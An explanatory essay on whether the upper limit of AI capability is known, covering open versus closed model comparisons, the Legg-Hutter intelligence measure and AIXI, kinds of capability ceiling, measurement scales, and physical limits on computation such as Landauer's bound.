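# Whether the maximum capability of AI is known, and what that means for judging today's open models

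## The question and the argument behind it

An open model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can run by downloading its weights, the trained numbers that determine its behaviour. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed host. The most capable models at a given date, called frontier models, are closed, and open models have trailed them by months. People who build on these systems disagree about how much that lag matters. Some hold that open models already do what most people need from AI, or soon will. A common reply is that nobody can know this, because nobody knows how capable AI can become. If machines at or far beyond human level are possible, a model that seems good enough in 2026 may later seem weak.

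The disagreement has practical consequences. A hospital or ministry that builds on an open model keeps control of it but gives up whatever a better closed model would have added. Governments must also decide whether to allow capable open models at all. Open models are the only kind of AI that can truly belong to its user, but nobody can keep them from criminals. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* recounts that more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta, came out in favour of open models in the summer of 2026.

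### The systems in question

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, and the leading ones also handle images and sound. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model learns from examples instead of following rules written by programmers. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of connected simple processing units. The strengths of the connections are called weights, and during training an algorithm adjusts them when the model makes mistakes. Pre-training comes first and takes weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems.

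Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. A large model needs tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million, with $1 billion to $10 billion likely for the next generation. So far, more compute has fairly regularly produced better models. Better algorithms also help, since they reach the same result with fewer calculations. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly growth trends from the past decade: a factor of about 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly rise in effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it). They warn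 that each factor is uncertain and that the product is more so.

A system's capability depends on more than its weights. A model can use extra compute while answering to work through intermediate steps, and developers can add scaffolding, which is software that lets it plan, use tools and act on a computer. An agent is a model with scaffolding that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. Genewein and colleagues report that a recent AI run translated Bun, a software tool with some 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Open models are harder to judge because the same downloaded file can perform quite differently depending on the compute and scaffolding its users give it.

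Most comparisons between open and closed models rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to usefulness. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model that scores 90% on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build a working application. Benchmarks may overstate the usefulness of open models in particular. According to *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, closed models have tended to be more robust and more useful than open models with similar scores, though this is an informed observer's impression rather than a measurement.

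Most open models are also only partly open. Their developers release the weights but keep the training data, and often the training code, private. Not everyone who downloads a model can run it, either. According to *Open-weights AI models have become good enough*, a software developer's post from July 2026, a desktop machine that costs about $5,000 can run models of up to 100 or 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The two Chinese models that the developer tried, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, have 2.8 trillion and 2.6 trillion. Anyone without a data centre has to rent models of that size from a hosting company. This is much like renting a closed model, except that the customer can change hosts.

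*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports scores on an index for comparing models over time. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, led the open models with 337 and was about three months behind. Amazon's Ergo was the best American open model, with 323.

### The argument in four premises

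People who claim that open models suffice usually have a particular kind of work in mind. In the July 2026 trial, the developer had Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 build a web application from the same specification. The results were very similar, and another AI model reviewed all three favourably, rating Fable slightly ahead. The developer concluded that open models had crossed a threshold for serious programming work that closed models crossed in October or November 2025. The trial is weak evidence because one person ran it and an AI model judged the results, but it did test a real job. Raffel (2026) suggests in *When will language models be good enough?* that even smaller open models may already suffice for some tasks, and has elsewhere predicted that language models will soon help meaningfully with most tasks, whether or not the open ones catch up.

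The reply has no single author. It circulates in forum discussions and commentary, often in no more than a line or two. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Three AI Pills* (2026), tells of a user who wrote to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the company's model Sol did everything the user wanted and was all the user would ever need. Altman reposted the message to say that this was wrong. Mowshowitz agrees with Altman, and remarks in the same essay that no one knows where the physical limits lie. The full argument has four premises, the last of which is meant to follow from the others:

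1. The maximum capability of AI is unknown.
2. It may lie at or far above human level.
3. Beside a system at that level, today's models would look inadequate.
4. So calling an open model "sufficiently capable" now is premature.

Evidence on premise 1 comes from theoretical work on the limits of computation and learning, and from the record of how well trends and forecasts have held up. Evidence on premise 2 comes from comparing machines with brains, and from the fields in which machines have already surpassed people. Premise 3 depends on which tasks a better system could do that present ones cannot, and on how much people would gain from having them done. Premise 4 depends on what users need, what they do when a better model appears, and what their rivals or attackers have.

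It is easy to accept that the maximum is unknown. Genewein and colleagues expect it to remain difficult to predict when progress will level off, and at what height. Bengio and colleagues note that the relation between training compute and performance has held while models grew a millionfold, but they add that it is an observed regularity and could break down at larger scales. They also set out four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace, or accelerates until AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks. The OECD considers all four plausible. If specialists cannot narrow down the next four years further than that, they can hardly know the maximum. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini also argues for wide margins of error.

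But not knowing the ceiling, the level that a given kind of system cannot pass, is no evidence that the ceiling is high. Someone who cannot rule out a stall in progress by 2030 can justifiably tell the user of an open model only that far better systems might be coming.

Premise 2 is a weak claim, because it uses the word "may". Genewein and colleagues go further and argue that AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts many AI systems working together. Faster computers speed up a machine's processing and enlarge its working memory, and its owner can copy it along with everything it has learned. These advantages, which no brain has, are good reasons to doubt that human-level AGI (a system that matches a typical person on most cognitive tasks) is a natural stopping place. They are weaker reasons to expect superintelligence, which would far exceed even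 large groups of experts on virtually all tasks, because they don't show how large AI's advantage would be. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that diminishing returns, or hard limits on effective compute, might determine how capable machines become.

Premise 3 contains more unstated assumptions. Comparing a model with a better one can change how it looks without changing what it does. An open model that drafts an acceptable contract today will draft the same contract the day after a superintelligence arrives. Genewein and colleagues think it highly plausible that today's abilities will become a cheap commodity even if the most capable models stop improving. They assume that the computing cost of a fixed piece of work falls by a factor of four each year, which they consider conservative. Work that costs $1 billion in compute now would then cost about $250,000 in six years. They make an exception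 for adversarial situations such as cyber-defence, where a cheap old ability is of little use if the attacker has a new one.

However, people's needs change. Mowshowitz observes that many things that were not worth doing before AI are worth doing now. People tend to discover such uses after a tool appears, so someone who has never worked with a more capable system has little basis for saying they would have no use for it.

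The step to premise 4 therefore needs an unstated assumption that whether a model is sufficient depends on how far it is from the best system that could exist. That assumption is false for a fixed task with a fixed standard of quality, so the maximum capability of AI is irrelevant there. The maximum does matter a great deal to a forecast that some open model is all anyone will ever need. In one message to Altman, the user both reported that an open model was sufficient for their own work and made such a forecast. The user was the better judge of their own work, so Altman had grounds to dispute only the forecast.

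### Whether a ceiling exists, and whether AI is near it

People on both sides often confuse the question of whether AI capability has an upper bound with the question of whether present systems are close to it. Mowshowitz complains that commentators establish that a bound exists and then proceed as if they had established that present systems are near it. A bound can be too distant to matter, as the speed of light is for cars. Progress can also stall well below any known physical limit. For its scenario of stalled progress, the OECD chose the historical parallel of passenger aircraft, which grew rapidly faster from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots for practical reasons.

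The two questions need different evidence. Physics and mathematics can show that a bound exists, but whether AI is near a ceiling depends on performance trends, money, and engineering. Judgements about how close AI is to a ceiling quickly go out of date. In 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which the critic Gary Marcus called "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming", Newport asked in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* whether the AI then in use was about as good as it would be for a while. AI soon improved further. Genewein and colleagues list later results that include a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI generated in a single batch, many of them with proofs that a computer can check. These results show that the systems of 2025 were not at a ceiling, though they don't show that no ceiling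 exists.

According to Mowshowitz, the opposite error is also common. People correctly point out that a superintelligence would not be all-powerful, then conclude that it would be a fairly ordinary technology. Genewein and colleagues agree that even a system far beyond human level would be subject to physical limits and to the inherent difficulty of some computations, but they do not conclude that it would be ordinary. Such limits leave plenty of room for machines that outperform any human organisation.

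Another possibility, which a reader raised in a comment on Mowshowitz's essay, is that intelligence is like roundness. A ball can always be made rounder, but each improvement makes less difference than the last. Capability would then have no ceiling, but its usefulness would still level off. The commenter did not know whether this was true, or what evidence would support it. This levelling off would not end competition between models. Interconnects' *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* (2026) reports no barriers to progress so far, but expects that if a limit on intelligence did cap usefulness, the closed laboratories would turn to delivering more intelligence per second or per watt.

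The prospects of open models depend more on how close AI is to a capability ceiling than on whether one exists. In a comment thread at Interconnects, one participant argues that slower progress would give cheap, "good enough" alternatives more time to spread, and that a real plateau would bring down the leading laboratories. A ceiling far above current capabilities would have neither effect.

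## What "maximum capability" could mean

People who say that the maximum capability of AI is unknown seldom define the maximum. Theorists have defined one exactly, as the highest possible value of a mathematical score for intelligence. This definition does not establish how capable a real machine can become, and people who talk about a limit to AI often mean something quite different.

### The Legg-Hutter score

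*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) first defines intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this precise, Legg and Hutter imagine an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Almost any game, test or job fits this format. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses the number of heads, earning a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

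The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a trillion random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) weights each environment in the sum, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

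Some such weighting is necessary, because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is preferable. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

Suppose only three environments existed. In the alternation game, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. In the slide game, it can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down. The third environment is chess. The two simple games come from Legg and Hutter, but the program lengths and rewards below are invented for illustration.

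| Environment | Program length | Weight | Chess program's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation game | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Slide game | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | | | **about 0.001** | **0.25** |

The chess program plays perfectly, yet the learner's score is 256 times as high. If the learner also mastered chess, its score would rise by only about 0.001. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic program that keeps statistics on which actions have led to rewards. They do not know where people would rank, but they suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input.

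### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

An agent that earned the full reward in all three environments would score about 0.376. Even the best possible agent might score lower, because it does not know at the start which environment it is in and may lose some reward while finding out. In 2000, Hutter described AIXI, an agent that handles this problem as well as any agent can.

AIXI begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by simplicity as in the score. After each observation it updates the weights by the rules of probability, so hypotheses that predicted the observation gain weight and those that ruled it out disappear. Before each action it considers every possible future and its probability, then picks the action with the highest expected reward. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because it will choose an experiment whenever the knowledge gained is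 likely to bring in more reward later than the experiment gives up now.

AIXI has the highest average score, but not the highest score in every environment. Legg and Hutter describe a questioner who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?", handing over the note whenever the player says yes. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player will say yes, and the questioner then shoots them. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) also points out that no agent can have an average score of exactly 1 or 0, because one of the environments always gives the full reward and another never gives any.

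For pure prediction, theorists can say how good the ideal is. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a result about Solomonoff induction, the prediction method on which AIXI is based. Solomonoff induction starts out knowing nothing about the source of the data, yet it makes almost as few errors as a predictor that already knows the true probabilities. If the informed predictor makes E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus some multiple of the square root of E. When E is 10,000, that is at most 10,000 plus some multiple of 100.

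No computer can run AIXI, because finding the shortest program for an environment requires knowing which programs eventually finish, and no general procedure can determine that. Even if all the program lengths were known, working through every possible future would be infeasible in practice. Some incomputable quantities can still be found by a program that runs forever, keeps revising its answer, and eventually settles on the right one. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI's exact choices cannot be found even this way, partly because it is so hard to establish whether two actions are exactly equally good. Such a program does exist for an agent that comes within a small margin of the optimum, but nobody can tell at any given moment whether it has run long enough.

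Genewein and colleagues therefore describe AIXI as the endpoint of a continuum, which increasingly powerful machines can approach from below. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which engineers cannot immediately use to build a combustion engine. Algorithms that approximate AIXI exist and improve with more compute, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. In their paper on universal priors, Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can come as close to the top score as one likes. Their proof uses an agent that looks up AIXI's early moves in an enormous table, which they show exists but give no method for filling in. After those moves the agent can do anything, because rewards in the distant future count for so little.

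So the maximum has been defined, but how intelligent a physical machine can be is unknown. Legg and Hutter left computing resources out of their definition. They argue that a rat with human problem-solving abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. But a real machine needs time and energy for each calculation, and the definition does not cover how much intelligence is possible with a given amount of each.

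The definition also can't be used to measure how far a particular open model is from the maximum. AIXI is a method of learning, so Genewein and colleagues say it should be compared with a model's architecture and training method, or the trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has already seen the same training data. A specialised system may even do better than AIXI on a narrow set of benchmarks. AIXI's advantage becomes certain only as the set of tasks grows very broad.

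### Disputes over the definition

The length of a program depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. Changing machines has little effect on complexity, because it adds at most the length of a program that translates between them. The choice of machine can make an enormous difference to an agent, however, because one bad early action may be impossible to undo. Hibbard (2014) notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that someone free to pick the reference machine can make any agent's score depend almost entirely on a single environment of their choice.

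Leike and Hutter show that the score, which Hutter co-invented, can depend heavily on the choice of reference machine. They construct an environment that gives no reward ever again if the agent takes the action AIXI would choose first, and full reward forever if it takes any other. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. An AIXI designed for a different machine scores close to zero on this one. There is also a machine on which an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

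Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, and nobody would choose one in good faith. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness (2011) found some support for this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, which turned the definition into a practical test. They sampled random programs from one simple machine, and small modifications to the machine left the results qualitatively unchanged. They acknowledge that this is a single data point. There is no accepted rule for which machines count as natural, so "the most intelligent possible agent" has a definite meaning only after someone picks a machine.

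The preference for simple environments is also open to dispute. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019), an agent's score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text. An agent could in principle score close to the maximum and still be poor at law or medicine, which no one could describe so briefly.

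The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They also note the standard point in decision theory that the best action usually depends on the state of the world. Without weights on the possible environments, there is generally no best agent. Genewein and colleagues reject the idea that these weights are arbitrary and derive them from first principles of information theory. But a rule for what to believe before seeing any evidence is not evidence about which tasks the world contains, so their derivation does not resolve the economists' doubt.

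The theory also has trouble with multiple agents, because AIXI is not computable and so cannot include itself or another AIXI among the computable environments it considers. If several such agents compete, their predictions need not converge on the truth. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) widens the set of environments so that it can contain other universal agents.

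The most important objection for open models is that people care about only some computable tasks. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that any measure of intelligence needs a well-defined scope, and that the tasks relevant to humans are the only scope people can meaningfully assess at present. *Universal Intelligence* presents its measure's independence from any human viewpoint as a strength, whereas Chollet considers a human frame of reference necessary.

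Human abilities are rather narrow. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. Playing chess much better than he does is not computationally difficult. People also cannot navigate by echolocation the way some animals do.

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports on a public argument over the same issue in December 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that brains and AI models could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He may well be right, but users benefit only from what an AI system can learn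 with the time and data it actually gets.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks that interest humans now or will in the future, though a strict restriction would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. Someone choosing between an open and a closed model needs to know the maximum capability on that smaller set, but no theorem establishes it.

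But the lack of a single universal scale does not mean that the maximum is human level. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the companion website to their book on superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that intelligence is not one simple quantity. They point out that this is also true of animals, and that people are still far ahead of chimpanzees.

### Six kinds of ceiling

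Under any of these definitions, AI could stop improving for several unrelated reasons. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a study of what might happen if AI systems build their own successors, lists six kinds of ceiling:

1. **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world. It could still lose a game that was stacked against it, and it might find chaotic systems impossible to predict.
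2. **Intelligence per unit of resource.** Even with ideal hardware and algorithms, a machine that draws on one star has less to work with than one that draws on a galaxy. Expanding beyond the solar system would be slow.
3. **The hardware paradigm.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the computation that physics allows for the same resources.
4. **The algorithmic paradigm.** The best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than some other kind of program running on the same computers.
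5. **Training data.** Some knowledge is hard to put into words, such as how a carpenter judges timber by touch. A very intelligent system might lack such skills simply because nobody could train it in them.
6. **Earlier stalls.** Progress may stop before any of these limits because of weaknesses in the AI that started the process. Ord doubts, for instance, that an agent would get very far by redesigning its own scaffolding again and again while the model inside stayed the same.

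We can't infer from one low ceiling how high the others are. If chips stopped improving tomorrow, better algorithms might still do more with the chips that already exist. Engineers can escape some ceilings by changing their methods, for example by switching to another kind of hardware, but nobody can escape the limits of intelligence itself. In practice, capability at any given time is limited by the lowest ceiling that nobody has yet found a way around.

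Someone who thinks that physics leaves enormous room for improvement and someone who expects neural networks to stall soon can both be right. Ord observes that discussions of self-improving AI sometimes tacitly assume that the process would stop only at the limits of intelligence, and then treat the resulting system as all-knowing or perfectly rational. The process might stop well short of those limits, and two such processes might stop at different levels of capability.

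Ord also distinguishes ceilings on capability from limits on how fast it can grow. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology might take decades, while improving pre-training takes months. If each round of improvement takes some minimum time, capability can keep rising, but its growth rate is limited. An organisation that plans five years ahead might find it hard to tell a very slow rise from a ceiling.

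### How the distance to the top depends on the scale

People could agree on which ceiling matters and how to rank all AI systems by capability, yet still disagree about how far away the ceiling is, because a ranking does not determine what numbers to assign to the systems. Ord thinks this problem is much less widely recognised than the lack of an agreed definition of intelligence.

Chess ratings are a good example. The Elo system, which ranks players by their results, assumes that each player has a strength. The ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds that one beats the other, so a player ten times as strong as an opponent wins ten games for every loss. An Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, adjusted by arbitrary constants. On the usual scale, a tenfold increase in strength adds 400 points. The table, which leaves out draws, shows an imaginary program that gains 400 points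 with each new version until it reaches a ceiling at version 5.

| Version | Elo rating | Strength relative to version 1 | Games won against version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2000 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 2400 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 3 | 2800 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 4 | 3200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 5 (ceiling) | 3600 | 10,000 | 99.99% |

By Elo rating, version 3 has covered half the distance from version 1 to the ceiling. By strength, it has covered about 1%, and by games won against version 1, about 98%. Progress is linear in Elo but exponential in strength. Ord mentions papers that contrast other fields with chess, where AI supposedly improves only linearly. Those papers could equally have reported that chess programs improve exponentially in strength.

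The same difficulty affects comparisons between open and closed models. On the index that Raschka reported in December 2026, the best closed model was 31 points ahead of the best open one. That number alone doesn't show whether the gap is large, because a different scale could stretch or shrink it. The open models' lag of about three months is more robust, because rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't change when each model first reached a given level. The lag still depends on which tasks the index includes.

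Elo and strength either both have a ceiling or both lack one, because Elo rises with the logarithm of strength, which grows without limit if strength does. With other pairs of measures, one can have a ceiling while the other has none. For example, engineers often describe a system by its mean time between failures, the average time it works before making a mistake. A system that performs one-hour tasks with 90% reliability fails about once every 10 hours. At 99% reliability it fails once every 100 hours, and at 99.9% once every 1,000. As reliability approaches its maximum of 100%, the time between failures grows without limit, though both measures describe the same system.

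Ord compares this to an episode in the history of physics. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a mathematical description of a black hole in which a quantity became infinite at the edge. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates and did not correspond to anything in nature.

One of the best-known measures of AI progress is the time horizon, estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is roughly how long a task can be, in human working time, before a system becomes unreliable at it. Time horizons have grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps faster. But the test consists of routine professional work on a computer, and its longest tasks take a person 16 hours. Ord argues that even an infinite time horizon would show only that a system never fails at that kind of work. Such a system might still lack creativity or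 the ability to keep learning, and another system might solve much harder problems with far less compute.

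## How much more computation physics allows

The hardware ceiling is the easiest to estimate of the six kinds Ord lists, because physics sets a minimum energy for some steps of a computation. Dividing the available energy by that minimum gives a rough upper bound on how much computing ordinary kinds of computer could do.

### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

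E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. Erasing a bit that might be 0 or 1 leaves it at 0 in either case, which lowers the entropy, or disorder, of the memory. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the memory lost, and they gain it as heat. The same holds for any step that loses information, such as adding 2 and 3 to get 5, because the 2 and the 3 can't be recovered from the 5 alone.

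At room temperature (300 kelvins), the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, could erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. A colder computer has a lower minimum, but on Earth the energy needed to cool it cancels out the saving.

Engineers measure the work of AI chips in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, converts erasures into operations on 8-bit numbers. Each operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it loses 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, the limit is therefore 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Forethought estimates that today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, which leaves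 room for a three-million-fold improvement, or 6.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

The figure for today's chips is about right. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, 2023). For Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) gives a speed of 1.75 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations per second for each piece of silicon. A rack of 144 such pieces draws 225 kilowatts, which works out at 1.1 × 10¹³ operations per joule. With 8-bit numbers, the same chips would perform roughly half as many operations per joule, so the gap to the limit is slightly wider than Forethought calculated.

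Better transistors alone would not close the gap. *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* calculates that a transistor in a 2020 chip used 1,175 times Landauer's minimum each time it switched, so better transistors could improve efficiency by only about three orders of magnitude. The rest of Forethought's 6.5 orders of magnitude come from using fewer switches per operation. At 10¹³ operations per joule, one operation uses as much energy as switching that 2020 transistor 30,000 times, whereas Forethought's ideal chip needs only ten erasures. Real chips also use energy to send data along wires, and data centres need more for cooling. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), less than half of the power in an AI data centre goes to the chips themselves.

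Landauer's limit, however, applies only to steps that lose information. A reversible computer would keep enough information at each step to reconstruct the inputs, so it would not have to use the minimum energy the limit sets. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) describes a way to approach reversible computing with ordinary transistors. In adiabatic switching, a circuit moves electric charge gradually and recovers much of the energy instead of releasing it as heat. The Sandia researchers see potential for a more than hundredfold gain in raw efficiency, though gradual switching also makes each transistor slower.

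Reversible computers would still face a limit on speed. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, because a system's energy limits how fast it can change from one state to another. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵. A machine at Lloyd's limit would have to use the energy of its entire mass for computation, and nobody knows how to build one.

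### The Forethought estimate, line by line

Forethought expects effective compute to rise in three ways: better chip technology, better software and more chip production.

| Source of growth | Forethought's arithmetic | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 5 to match the efficiency of human learning, plus 4 to 10 to surpass it | about 12 |
| Chip technology | 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, against 10¹³ today | about 6 |
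| Chip production on Earth | 100 times the share of electricity, 3,000 times the energy | about 5 |
| Chip production with all the Sun's output | a billion times more energy again | 9 more |
| **Total** | | **23 on Earth, 32 with the Sun** |

Rounding alone accounts for a factor of ten, because the unrounded figures are 6.5 orders of magnitude for chip technology and 5.5 for production on Earth. Genewein and colleagues calculated that effective compute grew tenfold a year over the past decade. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach the Earth total in 23 years.

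Software makes up about half of that total and rests on the weakest inputs. Forethought assumes that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations and that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If an operation in GPT-6 were as useful as one in a brain, GPT-6 would be 100,000 times less efficient at learning than a person, which gives the first 5 orders of magnitude. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 because it argues that brains are also far from optimal, since people spend little of their lives in focused study and have to coordinate through language, and evolution is a blind search. The resulting range is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, and Forethought uses the midpoint, 12.

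The lifetime figure corresponds to a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for about 30 years. Nobody has measured that rate, which depends on how much of a neuron's activity counts as computation. A rate of 10¹³ would raise the software line by two orders of magnitude, and a rate of 10¹⁷ would lower it by two. The figure also leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain before birth. Counting that as part of the computation needed for human learning would narrow the gap.

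The GPT-6 figure is out of date. Forethought published its note in March 2025, before GPT-6 existed, and assumed that GPT-6's training compute would exceed GPT-4's by the same factor as GPT-4's had exceeded GPT-2's. OpenAI soon departed from this pattern, as explained in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Nesov estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ for the largest models of 2026.

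Data centres are also too small for a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP, which is about 5,000 times the size of GPT-4's. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects that by the end of 2027 one site will be able to do just over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month. Even that site would need almost two years for a run of 10²⁹ FLOP, so GPT-6's training run is very unlikely to have come close to that size.

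Replacing 10²⁹ with about 10²⁷ cuts the first step from 5 orders of magnitude to 3, and the whole software line from 12 to 10. The comparison still assumes that a model's operations are as useful as a brain's. The other 7 orders of magnitude came from a judgement about how far software could surpass the brain, which no figure from 2026 can confirm.

For chip production, Forethought starts from an estimate that AI uses 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold. Some of that rise has already happened. Ostrovsky reports that AI computing alone drew tens of gigawatts by mid-2026, and even 20 gigawatts would be about 0.6% of the roughly 3,500 gigawatts that the world generates on average. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) still puts all data centres at around 1.5% of the world's electricity,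 however.

The factor of 3,000 for solar power on Earth is possible only in principle. The world used about 5 × 10²⁰ joules of primary energy in 2021, and 3,000 times that is more than a quarter of the sunlight that reaches the planet in a year. The further factor of a billion would require surrounding the Sun with collectors.

With the newer figure for training runs, the Earth total falls from 23 orders of magnitude to about 21. The true number could easily be five orders of magnitude higher or lower. At the low end of that range, 16, physics would still permit ten million billion times today's effective compute.

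### The limits of present chips

Most of this room lies beyond present technology. Almost all processors use a design called CMOS, in which transistors switch by charging and discharging. Ho and colleagues modelled the least energy a CMOS chip could use per operation by adding the energy for switching transistors to the energy for sending signals along wires. They assumed that each switch needs between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or about 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum, and that one operation takes 30 to 3,000 switches. They then drew values at random from these and similar ranges to see how much the results varied.

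Their central estimate is a 200-fold improvement on the H100, with a plausible range of 50 to 1,000. In 2023, Sandia National Laboratories estimated that conventional CMOS was only about a factor of ten from its limit, though that figure is for low-level efficiency, not a whole processor. Forethought uses the 200-fold estimate for current kinds of chips, so the remaining 4 of its 6 orders of magnitude depend on a successor to CMOS.

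Chips will not achieve the full 200-fold improvement soon. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020. At that pace, chips would take until about 2040 to achieve the full improvement. But some of the past gains came from using less precise numbers. Common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and there is little or no room to shrink them further.

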